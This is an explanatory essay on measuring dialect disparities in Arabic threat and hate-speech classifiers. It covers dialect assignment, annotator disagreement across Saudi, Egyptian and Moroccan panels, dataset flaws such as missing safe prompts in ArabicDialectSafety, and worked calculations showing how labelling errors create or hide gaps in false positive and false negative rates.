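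Models can score much higher on existing datasets than on ordinary traffic. Tonneau and colleagues measured average precision, which is the share of a model's flags that are right, averaged over thresholds from strict to loose. The best open-source Arabic model scored 25.8% on existing Arabic datasets and 5.8% on a random sample of one day's tweets. Part of this drop is expected because a model that scored tweets at random would have an average precision equal to the share of hateful tweets, which is tiny in a random sample. But the random sample also contained many insults that weren't hate speech. Among the Arabic tweets that the best system, Google's Perspective API, scored as most hateful, more were merely offensive than hateful.

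It is probably best to combine a keyword search with a random sample. The search supplies enough threats to study, and the sample shows how the LLM judges ordinary messages. Threats in the sample that contain no keyword also give a rough idea of what the search missed. The researcher should use both methods in every dialect, with native speakers putting equal effort into each keyword list.

### Assigning a dialect

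A researcher first has to decide whether to compare groups of people or varieties of language. A Moroccan who writes a threat in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) belongs in the Moroccan group if the question is whether the system treats Moroccans worse, but in the MSA group if the question is whether it interprets Moroccan Arabic correctly. It is worth recording both the writer's origin and the language variety of the text.

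**Location** is a reasonable guide to a writer's origin but a weaker guide to the variety they write in. Keleg and Magdy (2023), in *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny*, give the example of an Egyptian who lives in Kuwait. Only 1–2% of tweets carry a geotag, and profile locations can be jokes or out of date. Many people also write in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) wherever they live, so a sample labelled Moroccan by location makes Moroccan Arabic look easier for a model than it is.

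Words typical of a dialect identify it less reliably than they seem to. Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy (2025), in *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP*, had 33 people from 11 countries judge whether tweets were valid in their country's dialects. Of 978 dialectal tweets, 56% were valid in more than one of five regions and 12% in all five. One published list of supposedly Egyptian words matched 60 tweets, of which 36 were valid in Egyptian and only 21 in Egyptian alone. One cause of the false matches was حد (*hadd*), which means "someone" in Egyptian but "limit" in Modern Standard Arabic. The list also found only 13% of the tweets valid in Egyptian.

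The tweets such a list finds are likely to be more strongly dialectal than most. If a system performs poorly on dialect, testing it on these tweets will exaggerate how often it fails on the messages Egyptians usually write.

**Automatic identification** scales best, but Keleg and Magdy found that an encoder trained to label tweets with one of 18 countries matched the dataset's label only 51% of the time. Native speakers of seven dialects then checked 490 of its apparent errors and judged that 325 of the tweets (about 66%) were also valid in the dialect the model had chosen. The 51% figure therefore understates the encoder's accuracy, though about a third of the errors checked were real.

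Mistakes in assigning dialects usually make a disparity look smaller. Suppose the true false positive rates are 5% in one dialect and 15% in another, and a fifth of the messages in each group belong in the other. The measured rates are then 7% and 13%, and the 10-point gap shrinks to 6. The problem is worse if the dialect identifier and the threat classifier tend to fail on the same messages. An identifier that can't recognise unusual Moroccan spellings will leave those messages out of the Moroccan group, and they may be the ones the classifier gets wrong.

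**Native readers** can best judge which language or dialect a text belongs to. For *NADI 2024* (2024), an exercise in identifying Arabic dialects, annotators judged whether each of 1,120 tweets was valid in any dialect of their country, not just their own. This wording matters because people asked to pick a single dialect tend to pick their own too often, as Keleg and Magdy note. Yes-or-no answers from several readers in each country also allow a message to be labeled as valid in more than one dialect.

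A message that is valid in both Egyptian and Syrian Arabic can be counted in both groups or dropped. Counting it in both adds the same result to each group and brings their error rates closer. Dropping it leaves only the more distinctive messages. It is best to report the comparison both ways, since including shared messages is closer to what people write, while excluding them shows more clearly whether the dialect itself causes errors.

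### Keeping mixed text

Researchers often remove mixed text to tidy a dataset. Charfi and colleagues accepted only tweets in Arabic with correct spelling and valid grammar, although the dialects have no official spelling. Mulki and colleagues filtered out non-Arabic tweets and deleted emoji and digits from the rest. The tweets that Keleg and colleagues studied contain no Arabizi, although it is common in the Maghreb. A test that leaves out Arabizi and French can therefore miss errors on much of what Moroccans and Algerians write.

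Cleaning can also change what a message means. Before training their models, Charfi and colleagues deleted all non-Arabic characters. If a Moroccan fan wrote the violent verb in Arabic script and "tomorrow in the match" in French, this step would leave only the verb, and a joke would look like a threat. They also deleted stop words, very common words that carry little meaning on their own. Stop-word lists often include "not", so deleting these words could turn "I won't hit you" into "I hit you".

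A better approach is to keep the original message and record which scripts and languages it contains. Mixed messages can then form their own groups, such as Moroccan with French or Egyptian in Arabizi, and also count towards the results for all Moroccan or Egyptian messages. If the language filter misclassifies Arabizi before anyone sees it, the researcher needs to search for it separately, for example by finding words in Latin script that contain 3 or 7.

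### Harmless messages about violence

Almost any system will recognize "See you at six" as harmless. Most false positives are harmless messages that contain violent words, such as sporting boasts, curses, news reports, song lyrics and complaints about a threat that someone else made. These messages are so rare in a random sample that the overall false positive rate can hide a serious difference between dialects. Suppose 1% of harmless messages in each of two dialects contain violent words, and the system flags 30% of those in one dialect, 60% of those in the other, and no other harmless messages. The overall false positive rates are then 0.3% and 0.6%, which both look excellent.

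Each dialect needs its own set of harmless messages about violence. A few hundred is a sensible minimum, though the number depends on how small a difference between dialects the test must detect. With 30 messages, one changed answer moves the false positive rate by more than 3 percentage points. Even with 300 messages and a true rate of 10%, chance alone can move the result by 3 points in either direction.

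The mix of topics should also be similar across dialects and across labels. If the harmless Egyptian messages are football jokes and the harmless Moroccan ones are news reports, a difference in error rates may come from the difference between jokes and news rather than from the dialects. If every message about football is harmless and every message about neighbours is a threat, a classifier can get a perfect score from the topic alone.

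### The missing safe prompts in ArabicDialectSafety

ArabicDialectSafety, the collection of chatbot prompts in which MARBERTv2 did worst on Moroccan Arabic, has this problem with topics. Zaghouani and colleagues had annotators write unsafe questions in seven harm categories and then safe counterparts, but about 80% of the dataset is unsafe. Harmful messages are a small minority of ordinary traffic, although the paper describes the split as mirroring real-world prevalence.

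The safe prompts are also spread very unevenly across the varieties.

| Variety | Unsafe, Harming Others | Safe, Harming Others | Safe, Self-Harming or Harassment | Safe, Adult Content | MARBERTv2 macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 1,456 | 532 | 1,311 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Syrian | 787 | 196 | 799 | 540 | 0.96 |
| Moroccan | 484 | 146 | 506 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Egyptian | 252 | 0 | 0 | 203 | 0.96 |
| Algerian | 92 | 0 | 0 | 199 | 0.95 |
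| Palestinian | 398 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0.97 |

The other three categories (fraud, bullying and hate speech) have no safe prompts in any variety. According to the paper's text, Adult Content has none either, but the paper's table lists 1,342 safe prompts in that category. The column totals add up only if these prompts are in the Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian and Palestinian varieties.

The dataset therefore has no safe questions about violence in Egyptian, Algerian or Palestinian. A classifier could flag every Egyptian prompt about hitting someone without lowering its score, so the 0.96 doesn't measure how often the model wrongly flags harmless Egyptian messages about violence. Topic alone separates safe prompts from unsafe ones in Algerian and Palestinian, but only partly in Egyptian, where the adult prompts include 1,052 unsafe ones as well as the 203 safe ones, and all prompts on other topics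 are unsafe.

A prompt's variety can also predict its label. All 3,775 adult prompts in MSA are labeled unsafe, while all 400 in Palestinian are labeled safe. A model trained on the whole collection could learn that a question about sex is dangerous in MSA and harmless in Palestinian. This would look like skill on the test set, but in use the dataset would have caused a disparity in errors between the two varieties.

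These patterns help explain why the simple word-count classifier scored almost as well as MARBERTv2. Both learned from the full training set, including any accidental links between topic, variety and label. The four LLM judges, which scored much lower, saw only a few examples and had little chance to learn such links.

The paper's abstract calls these LLMs "frontier" models, but they are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Zaghouani and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might narrow the gap. The models classified 81% to 84% of the prompts correctly, but a system that always answered "unsafe" would be right on about 80%, so the paper was right to use macro-F1 rather than accuracy as its main measure.

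### How much of the Moroccan gap is real

The missing safe prompts make Egyptian, Algerian and Palestinian poor comparisons for Moroccan, but they can't explain why MARBERTv2 also did better on MSA and Syrian than on Moroccan, since all three have safe prompts on the same topics.

The paper doesn't give separate false positive and false negative rates for each variety, but its other figures are enough to estimate them. The Moroccan test set has 469 prompts. If its share of safe prompts matches that of the whole Moroccan collection, about 128 are safe and 341 unsafe. An accuracy of 87% means about 61 errors. The reported recall, which is the average of the model's accuracy on safe prompts and its accuracy on unsafe prompts, is also 87%. Together, these figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 17 safe prompts and missed about 44 unsafe ones. The same calculation works for MSA and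 Syrian.

| Variety | Estimated false positive rate | Estimated false negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| MSA | 4% | 2% |
| Syrian | 6% | 2% |
| Moroccan | 13% | 13% |

The published figures are rounded, so each estimate could be off by two or three points. Still, the model clearly missed a much larger share of unsafe prompts in Moroccan, and it probably flagged more of the safe ones too. Moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

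Easier topics in MSA and Syrian explain little of the gap. MARBERTv2 recognised adult content better than any other category, and the Moroccan prompts include none. But even if all the model's errors in MSA and Syrian fell on other topics, its error rate on those topics would be only about 3% in MSA and 4% in Syrian, compared with 13% in Moroccan. The number of prompts doesn't explain the gap either, since Moroccan has slightly more than Egyptian.

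Zaghouani and colleagues suggest that MARBERTv2 saw too little North African Arabic in its first stage of training. The Algerian labels can be guessed from a prompt's topic, so the model's score of 0.95 on Algerian is weak evidence against this explanation. When the model had to name the type of harm, where this shortcut doesn't help, it scored 0.80 on Algerian and 0.69 on Moroccan, compared with 0.91 or 0.92 on MSA, Syrian and Egyptian. These scores support the explanation, although the Algerian test was small, with 193 prompts spread over seven categories.

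The writers could also be responsible. The Syrian team wrote the Syrian, MSA and Palestinian prompts, which together make up 77% of the dataset. MARBERTv2 may have learned that team's habits, such as how it phrased a safe question, and then misjudged prompts by a different team. The Moroccan team may also have understood the task differently. One of its safe prompts under Harming Others asks whether a sister will be upset that the writer cut some clothes she had lent. This involves no violence, so the 146 safe Moroccan prompts in that category may include few about violence.

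The Moroccan team could separate the two explanations by writing a few hundred prompts in MSA. If the model did badly on those too, the likely cause would be the team's style or labelling. If it did well, Moroccan Arabic itself would be the better explanation. For now, the gap is good evidence that this model does worse on these Moroccan prompts, but weaker evidence that it does worse on Moroccan Arabic in general.

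### Why chatbot prompts are not threats

In one unsafe Egyptian prompt, the writer asks how to make the gas cylinder explode in an uncle's house. This suggests that the writer intends serious harm, but it isn't a threat to the uncle, because the writer is asking a machine for help and the uncle never sees the message. Someone threatening the uncle probably wouldn't ask about method. They might mention an old quarrel, or just say "mind your gas cylinder", which looks like friendly advice to anyone who doesn't know the family.

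The writing rules make the difference larger. Zaghouani and colleagues told annotators to avoid exaggerated or film-like scenes and never to include real people or addresses. These rules are sensible for a dataset of chatbot requests, but they exclude some of the hardest cases for a threat classifier. Exaggeration makes "I'll slaughter you in the match" harmless, and a real address can make a polite message frightening.

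The prompts also come from a few people who imagined what others might ask. They wrote each prompt in one language or dialect and stopped when they felt they had covered the main types of question. Real senders mix languages, misspell words, and reply to earlier messages that the classifier may not see. A low error rate on the prompts is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate on real threats, though a large gap in error rates between dialects is still a useful warning.

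### Natural posts in ADHAR and L-HSAB

ADHAR and L-HSAB contain real posts, so their vocabulary and tone are more realistic. ADHAR also avoids the missing cells of ArabicDialectSafety. Charfi and colleagues aimed for at least 200 tweets for each combination of dialect and topic, half hateful and half not. Because of this balance, a model can't score well on ADHAR just by learning that tweets about religion are hateful.

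That balance disappears within the Maghrebi group, which combines several countries. By the paper's counts, 202 of the 303 Algerian tweets are hateful (67%), but only 35 of the 154 Tunisian ones are (23%). A classifier could therefore learn to treat Algerian words as a sign of hate, and the combined Maghrebi score would not show this. Researchers who plan to report results by country need to balance the data by country too.

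Charfi and colleagues also trained a simple neural network on one variety at a time and tested it on the others. Accuracy ranged from 64%, for a model trained on Egyptian and tested on Gulf, to 84%, for one trained on Gulf and tested on Levantine. The differences fit the idea that dialect matters, but each dialect had its own list of hateful keywords, so a model may also have failed because it had not been trained on the other dialect's keywords.

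L-HSAB is closer to the mix of posts around a political argument. About 62% of its tweets are normal, 30% abusive and 8% hateful. Many of the normal tweets come from the same heated discussions as the rest, so they test for false positives better than tweets on uncontroversial topics would. But the dataset covers only Syrian and Lebanese Arabic, so it can't be used to compare those dialects with Egyptian or Moroccan.

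Neither dataset has labels for threats. A researcher could relabel the tweets, but Charfi and colleagues chose theirs for hatred of a nationality, religion, race or ethnic group, so they would rarely include a threat to a neighbour over a parking space. Comparing threat judgments across dialects requires new messages, and relabelled tweets could supply at most some of the harmless ones.

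## Labelling texts when native speakers disagree

Native speakers often disagree about how to label a message. Usually three annotators label each one, and the majority answer becomes the reference label, which the model's answer has to match. A message on which the annotators disagree is a contested item. The two researchers who labelled the Arabic threat tweets at first disagreed on about one in six. It matters why annotators disagree, because if they make more mistakes in one dialect than in another, their labels can hide a model's bias or make a fair model look biased.

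Sometimes an annotator doesn't know the dialect. The phrase يعطيك العافية (*ya'tik al-'afiya*) is a wish for good health in Levantine Arabic, but Bergman and Diab (2022) note in *Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic* that it means "go to hell" in Moroccan Arabic. A Syrian annotator who reads it in a Moroccan quarrel may think the two people have made up. The remedy is to have a Moroccan annotator label the message.

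Some messages, such as a bare *adhbahak* ("I slaughter you"), are ambiguous even to people who know the dialect. Adding annotators won't settle what the sender meant, but showing annotators the previous few messages might. If those messages aren't available, recording the split vote is more accurate than assigning a confident label.

Annotators can also agree on what a message means but judge it differently because their norms differ. Suppose a father writes to his daughter's boyfriend, "Come near this house again and I'll break your legs." Both annotators understand the message, but one thinks this is how fathers talk and the other thinks it is a threat. The researcher has to decide whose judgement the test should follow, or report both.

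Some disagreement comes from carelessness. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) is a set of hate speech test sentences in many languages, with explicit labelling rules. When language experts reviewed the disagreements, they found that annotators had failed to apply the rules in the vast majority of cases. Better training and a second look can fix that. The cause of disagreement also matters for training models. In *Scaling and Disagreements*, Uma, Almanea and Poesio (2022) tested temperature scaling, which adjusts how confident a model's probabilities are. It worked when the disagreement came from overlapping labels, but not when it came from annotators' biases.

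### Annotators from other dialects

Keleg and colleagues (2024) analysed 15 public datasets, some of which contain the same texts labelled for different tasks. In every dataset, texts were assigned at random to speakers of different dialects. Keleg and colleagues used an automatic tool to score each text from 0, for Modern Standard Arabic, to 1, for strongly dialectal. They then sorted the texts into ten bands by score and counted how often all the annotators chose the same label. In 8 of the 12 datasets that weren't about identifying dialects, full agreement fell as the score rose. The total in the paper's abstract is 11 because it includes three dialect identification datasets, in which strongly dialectal texts are easier to place and agreement on them is higher.

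The evidence is weaker for the kinds of language closest to threats. Three of the 12 datasets concern offensive or hateful text, and only one of them, a set of YouTube comments labelled by an Iraqi, an Egyptian and a Libyan, shows the decline. One reason may be that a familiar word can be enough for annotators to choose a label. All three annotators called one strongly dialectal comment hateful, and it contains the MSA insult "you insect", which any of them would have recognised.

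Agreement of this kind doesn't show that the label is right. Three annotators who recognise "I slaughter you" but don't know the Moroccan words for "in the match" will all wrongly label the message a threat. Keleg and colleagues found that agreement dropped most consistently for texts that the majority considered harmless or neutral, perhaps because an annotator has to understand the whole text to rule out the other labels. If so, annotators who speak other dialects will tend to label harmless dialectal messages as threats.

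To measure accuracy, researchers need correct labels they can trust. In *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*, Abu Farha and Magdy (2022) asked 22 native Arabic speakers to judge 1,400 sentences whose writers had said whether they meant them sarcastically. On Gulf sentences, Egyptian annotators had an F1 score of 0.27 for detecting sarcasm and Maghrebi annotators 0.22, compared with 0.40 for the only Gulf annotator. On Maghrebi sentences, Egyptians scored 0.53 and Maghrebis 0.74.

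Abu Farha and Magdy sensibly recommend native annotators, but their results don't show that native annotators always do better. Levantine annotators matched or slightly beat the native speakers on Egyptian, Gulf and Maghrebi sentences. On Levantine sentences, all four groups scored within 0.04 of one another. The samples were small, with only 54 Maghrebi sentences, so the safest conclusion is that some non-native annotators do badly on some dialects.

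Bergman and Diab, who both worked at Meta, studied a task closer to judging threats: deciding whether to delete a post as hateful. They took about 3,000 Facebook posts from each of ten Arab countries and compared the decisions of annotators living in Morocco with those of experts on each country. The Morocco-based annotators agreed with the experts most often on Moroccan posts (87% of the time). They were also more lenient towards Moroccan posts than towards posts from any other country except Saudi Arabia.

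Bergman and Diab offer two explanations for the leniency. The annotators may have understood jokes and idioms that outsiders would take literally, or they may have given fellow Moroccans the benefit of the doubt. The annotators' high accuracy favours the first explanation. But the Moroccan posts may have been easier to label, since the Moroccan experts agreed with one another 92% of the time and the Egyptian experts only 64%.

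Sending each message to a native speaker is hard. Bergman and Diab first sorted posts mainly by IP address, and the experts then judged that 74% of the Arabic posts in the Saudi set weren't Saudi. Participants in *Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study of moderation in languages with few digital resources, said that technology companies tried to match posts with moderators who knew the language, but that poor identification software often sent posts to the wrong people.

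Annotators don't reliably notice these mistakes either. The Egyptians in Abu Farha and Magdy's study labelled more than half of the Levantine, Gulf and Maghrebi sentences as Egyptian. Bergman and Diab warn that the many other Arabs who know Egyptian from films and television may overestimate how well they understand it.

Keleg and colleagues suggest using native speakers of the dialect mainly for texts with high dialectness scores. Most Arabic speakers can label a text that is close to MSA, and software identifies the dialect of strongly dialectal texts more reliably. This could save a lot of work, because in 6 of the 15 datasets more than half the texts scored below 0.1. But I would be wary of relying on this approach for threats.

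 The words in *ya'tik al-'afiya* also exist in MSA, so the phrase might get a low score and go to someone who misreads it.

### Ambiguity and differing norms

Matching annotators to dialects does not remove other causes of disagreement. The three annotators of *ParsHate* (2026), a Persian hate speech dataset, were all women aged 25 to 35 with graduate degrees who had lived in Iran for more than 20 years. They still disagreed on 38% of the indirectly hateful tweets that relied on a cultural or historical reference, and on 27% of those that relied on sarcasm or figures of speech. Veiled threats often rely on references too, as in "remember what happened to your cousin".

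Annotators with different beliefs may disagree more. In *ArMIS* (Almanea and Poesio, 2022), a religiously conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman labelled 964 Arabic tweets for misogyny. Agreement (kappa) was 0.525 among all three and lowest, at 0.444, between the conservative man and the liberal woman. The moderate woman agreed almost as well with the man (0.552) as with the liberal woman (0.572), which suggests that belief mattered more than gender. But the study had only one annotator of each outlook, so the differences could also be personal.

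High agreement can mean that the annotators share the same biases. Almanea and Poesio raise this possibility to explain why some misogyny datasets report much higher agreement than others. A panel of three young men from Casablanca might agree almost perfectly on which threats are banter, but the women who receive those messages might disagree.

Researchers can try to suppress annotators' differences of opinion or preserve them. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) named these approaches prescriptive annotation, in which people apply the researcher's rules and set their own views aside, and descriptive annotation, in which they give their own views. A test of threat judgments needs rules for questions such as whether a curse counts as a threat. But no rule can settle whether a father who says he'll break a boyfriend's legs means it, so some differences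 will remain.

Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026), in *ALTO*, took the prescriptive approach to labelling online abuse of women. Their dataset includes 954 Levantine Arabic texts, 32 of which are labelled "threats and incitement". Two native speakers labelled the texts, and an expert settled their disagreements. After each of the first two batches, the team discussed the disagreements and clarified the rules, and the annotators then relabelled the earlier texts.

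Agreement on the type of harm was still only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.538. That figure covers every type of harm, so agreement on threats alone could be higher or lower. Zhang and colleagues recruited only women as annotators because this abuse mostly targets women. A researcher testing threat judgments could similarly recruit annotators who resemble the people receiving the threats.

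### Contested comments in three dialects

The most detailed study of disagreement within Arabic dialects measures sexism, not threats. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) present MuDAS, a dataset of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. They collected comments from 68 videos on topics such as marriage and women's work. They oversampled comments that a small language model had predicted to be sexist, so MuDAS doesn't show how common sexism is on YouTube.

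Three native speakers labelled all the comments in each dialect. Each annotator was a citizen of the dialect's country, had been born there and still lived there. An early pilot had required only residence, and some of its participants gave labels very different from everyone else's. Bazaid and Zubiaga also dropped 739 comments that fewer than two of the three annotators recognised as being in their own dialect.

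| | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 2,257 | 2,149 | 2,325 |
| Contested | 37.8% | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| Kappa | 0.486 | 0.565 | 0.533 |
| Sexist by majority vote | 42.7% | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Sexist according to each annotator (range) | 37–49% | 32–36% | 33–55% |
| AraBERT macro-F1 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra macro-F1 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The annotators split on 34.1% of the comments, and kappa was 0.532. Carelessness explains only part of this disagreement. The annotators correctly labelled 98% of the test comments with clear answers, and when they saw a comment again, they repeated their earlier label 93% of the time. Random slips at the rate implied by the repeated labels would split a panel of three on only about 10% of comments.

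Unfamiliar dialect doesn't seem to explain the disagreement either. Within each dialect, strongly dialectal comments were no more likely to be contested than those closer to MSA. This is what we would expect if matching annotators to dialects works, and it differs from what Keleg and colleagues found with randomly assigned annotators. Most of the remaining disagreement in MuDAS probably comes from ambiguity and differing norms.

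Bazaid and Zubiaga tested two encoders (MARBERT and AraBERT), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and four smaller Arabic-focused LLMs. The encoders and GPT-5.6 Terra disagreed with the majority label on 9–23% of unanimous comments and 30–45% of contested ones, where one of the three annotators disagreed with the other two. A randomly chosen annotator would disagree with the majority on a third of the contested comments, so these three models did not do much worse.

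GPT-5.6 Terra and AraBERT had similar macro-F1 scores on the three dialects combined, at 0.80 and 0.77. But false positives made up 71–86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors, compared with 42–58% of the encoders'. The encoders more often missed sexism that contained no obvious insult, such as a comment that a wife's duty is to obey.

A single coder sorted 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra had wrongly flagged as sexist and both encoders had classified correctly. The largest group, 35 comments, was religious advice about women's dress or behaviour. In one, an Egyptian commenter tells a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation and not a choice. All three annotators had judged 23 of these 35 comments not sexist, so disagreement among them can't explain those errors. The prompt also included the annotators' definition of sexism. A separate test is needed to find out whether the model would also mistake religious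 curses for threats.

The model's apparent accuracy also depended on which annotator supplied the labels. On the Moroccan test comments, GPT-5.6 Terra disagreed with the most lenient annotator 27% of the time and with each of the other two 16–17% of the time.

### The Egyptian gap

Every LLM scored lowest on Egyptian. GPT-5.6 Terra, with examples in its prompt, scored 0.073 lower on Egyptian than its average on the other two dialects, and the four Arabic-focused models scored 0.092 to 0.166 lower. The encoders showed no clear gap.

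Bazaid and Zubiaga first checked whether the mix of comments explained this, since the Egyptian set had fewer sexist comments and fewer contested ones. They calculated each model's error rate for comments with zero, one, two and three "sexist" votes, pooling all three dialects, and applied those rates to the Egyptian mix. This predicted a gap of at most 0.027, so the mix explains little of the observed gap.

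The Egyptian comments were the most dialectal on average. Within each dialect, however, GPT-5.6 Terra's error rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher on the most dialectal quarter of comments than on the least dialectal quarter. The increase was statistically clear for only two of the Arabic-focused models.

The remaining possible explanations are the topics of the Egyptian comments, the models' grasp of Egyptian Arabic, and the annotators. The Egyptian annotators called the fewest comments sexist. If they were more lenient than the others, a model that applied one standard everywhere would seem to make more false positives on Egyptian comments. The adjustment for votes can't rule this out, because the same Egyptian annotators cast those votes. A comment that got no "sexist" votes from them might have got one from a Saudi panel.

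Bazaid and Zubiaga plan to have new Egyptian annotators label some of the comments and to have each panel label comments from the other dialects. The first test would show whether the original Egyptian panel was unusual. The second would show whether the three communities judge the same comments differently, provided the annotators understand them.

### How labelling errors create or hide a gap

Suppose a model is equally accurate in two dialects. In each, it reads 1,000 invented messages, catches 90 of the 100 real threats and flags 45 of the 900 non-threats. In the first dialect, all the labels are correct, so the measured false negative rate is 10% and the measured false positive rate is 5%. In the second, the annotators miss 20 of the threats and label 90 of the non-threats as threats. The annotators' mistakes are independent of the model's, so the model flags 90% of real threats and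 5% of non-threats however the annotators labelled them.

| Messages in the second dialect | Number | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats labelled as threats | 80 | 72 |
| Non-threats labelled as threats | 90 | 4.5 |
| Total labelled as threats | 170 | 76.5 |
| Real threats labelled as non-threats | 20 | 18 |
| Non-threats labelled as non-threats | 810 | 40.5 |
| Total labelled as non-threats | 830 | 58.5 |

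The model appears to miss 93.5 of 170 threats, a false negative rate of 55%, and to flag 58.5 of 830 non-threats, a false positive rate of 7%. The counts include half messages because they are averages. An auditor would report a 45-percentage-point gap in missed threats between two dialects, even though the model is equally good in both.

The false negative rate suffers most because non-threats are so much more common. Mislabelling just 10% of them produces more false "threats" than there are correctly labelled real ones. In general:

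measured false negative rate = 1 − [p(1 − m)t + (1 − p)wf] / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)w]

Here p is the share of messages that are real threats, m is the share of threats that annotators miss, and w is the share of non-threats that they label as threats. The model flags a share t of real threats and a share f of non-threats. If only 1% of messages were threats and everything else stayed the same, the measured false negative rate would be 89%.

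Annotators and models often make the same mistakes. A Moroccan phrase that outsiders don't know may also be rare in a model's training data, and an encoder can learn mistakes directly from its annotators. In MuDAS, the same nine people labelled both the training and test comments, so some of the encoders' accuracy may come from copying those people's habits.

When annotators and the model make the same mistakes, the labels can hide a real gap in the model's accuracy between dialects. Suppose the model really is worse in the second dialect, where it misses 30 of the 100 threats and flags 135 of the 900 non-threats. The annotators make the same number of mistakes as before, but only on messages that the model also gets wrong. Judged against their labels, the model misses only 10 of the 170 messages labelled as threats and flags 45 of the 830 labelled as non-threats.

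| | True false negative rate | Measured | True false positive rate | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dialect, correct labels | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Second dialect, equally good model, independent label errors | 10% | 55% | 5% | 7% |
| Second dialect, worse model, shared errors | 30% | 6% | 15% | 5% |

The worse model now appears slightly better in the second dialect than in the first. Researchers sometimes try to save money by rechecking only the messages where the model and the labels disagree. Here they would recheck 55 messages and find that all 55 labels are correct. The 110 wrong labels are all on messages where the model and the annotators agree. To find them, researchers need people who know the dialect well to check a random sample of all the messages.

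### Majority labels, vote shares and individual votes

Even without mistakes, how a researcher combines the votes affects the result. Suppose three annotators, one strict, one moderate and one lenient, label another 1,000 invented messages.

| Votes for "threat" | Who voted "threat" | Messages | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody | 800 | 16 |
| 1 | The strict annotator | 60 | 30 |
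| 2 | The strict and moderate annotators | 40 | 28 |
| 3 | Everyone | 100 | 95 |

When three annotators label each message, a majority label counts a message as a threat if at least two of them call it one. With vote shares, a message with two votes counts as two-thirds of a threat and one-third of a non-threat, so the model adds one-third of a false positive by flagging it. With the individual votes, researchers can also calculate the model's error rates separately against each annotator's labels.

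| Reference | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 5.3% | 12.1% |
| Vote shares | 5.3% | 15.7% |
| Strict annotator | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| Lenient annotator | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| Unanimous messages only | 2.0% | 5.0% |

The model's answers are the same in every row. If a strict panel labelled one dialect and a lenient panel labelled another, the difference between the panels could look like a difference in how the model judges the two dialects.

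Majority labels are simple and suit an operator who has to make a yes-or-no decision. They work badly if only one annotator knows the dialect, because two people who misunderstood the message can outvote the one who understood it. Vote shares preserve the uncertainty but don't distinguish a misunderstanding from a difference of opinion. Individual votes are the best record to keep, since a researcher can calculate both majority labels and vote shares from them.

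Dropping contested messages makes a model look better than it is and removes many of the subtle cases. *MISO-BR* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese misogyny dataset, uses majority labels partly because requiring a unanimous vote for misogyny would have favoured explicit examples. Models trained on those examples would learn to recognise little else.

Models can also be trained on vote shares or individual votes, but the benefits in MuDAS were modest. Encoders trained on vote shares usually matched the annotators more closely on contested comments and less closely on unanimous ones. Neither method clearly changed macro-F1.

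A model's uncertainty also cannot reliably replace human votes. AUROC measures how well a score picks out contested comments. It is the chance that a random contested comment scores higher than a random unanimous one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best encoder in MuDAS reached 0.67, and a simple word-based classifier reached 0.60. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) reports 0.75 for a model's uncertainty across several questions about types of toxicity, but only 0.52 for uncertainty about sarcasm, coded language and the target of a comment. Many veiled threats depend on sarcasm, coded language or an unclear target, so an operator who sent only the model's uncertain cases to human reviewers could miss those threats.

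### A labelling procedure

A researcher who wants to compare threat judgments across dialects could proceed as follows.

1. Write one definition of a threat and give examples of it in every dialect. Have the annotators try it on about 100 messages per dialect, discuss the disagreements, and revise the rules. Then fix the rules and relabel the trial messages.
2. Recruit at least three native speakers for each dialect, and the same number for every dialect. The number matters because larger panels split more often. If each annotator has an independent 10% chance of dissenting, three annotators will split on 27% of messages and five on 41%.
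3. Test whether the annotators understand the dialect, for example by asking them to explain some messages in their own words. Let them pass on any message they don't understand, as Bergman and Diab recommend, and send it to someone else.
4. Have each annotator work alone and record every vote. When annotators are unsure, ask whether they don't know the words, can see two readings, or understand the message but find it borderline. Unknown words call for another annotator, and two readings call for more context. Borderline judgements should stay in the data as they are.
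5. To check whether one panel is stricter than another, have people who know both dialects well label some of each panel's messages, as for the seriousness ratings.
6. Ask experts in each dialect to recheck a random sample without seeing the earlier labels or the model's answers. Include plenty of messages labelled as non-threats, because that is where missed threats will be.
7. For each dialect, report the error rates against the majority labels and against each annotator. Give the share of contested messages, and report the model's results on contested and unanimous messages separately. A gap on unanimous messages is harder to blame on differences of opinion, though the annotators may still have made the same mistake.

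## Calculating the gap in error rates

An auditor can calculate the usual error measures from four counts: false positives (FP), false negatives (FN), true positives (TP, the threats that the system flags) and true negatives (TN, the non-threats that it passes).

- false positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN)
- false negative rate (FNR) = FN / (FN + TP)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are real threats. All three measures depend on the human labels, so labelling mistakes carry over into them.

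Suppose a system classifies 10,000 posts in each of two languages, A and B. In both, 0.5% of the posts are threats and the system catches 90% of them. Its false positive rate is 1% in A and 4% in B.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Threats flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Threats missed | 5 | 5 |
| Non-threats flagged | about 100 | 398 |
| Non-threats passed | about 9,850 | 9,552 |
| Precision | 31% | 10% |

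Almost a third of flags are correct in A, but only a tenth are in B. Non-threats outnumber threats by 199 to 1, so even false positive rates that look low, as both do here, produce more false flags than the 45 correct ones.

Precision therefore depends on prevalence, the share of all messages that are threats. If p is the prevalence, then:

precision = p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR]

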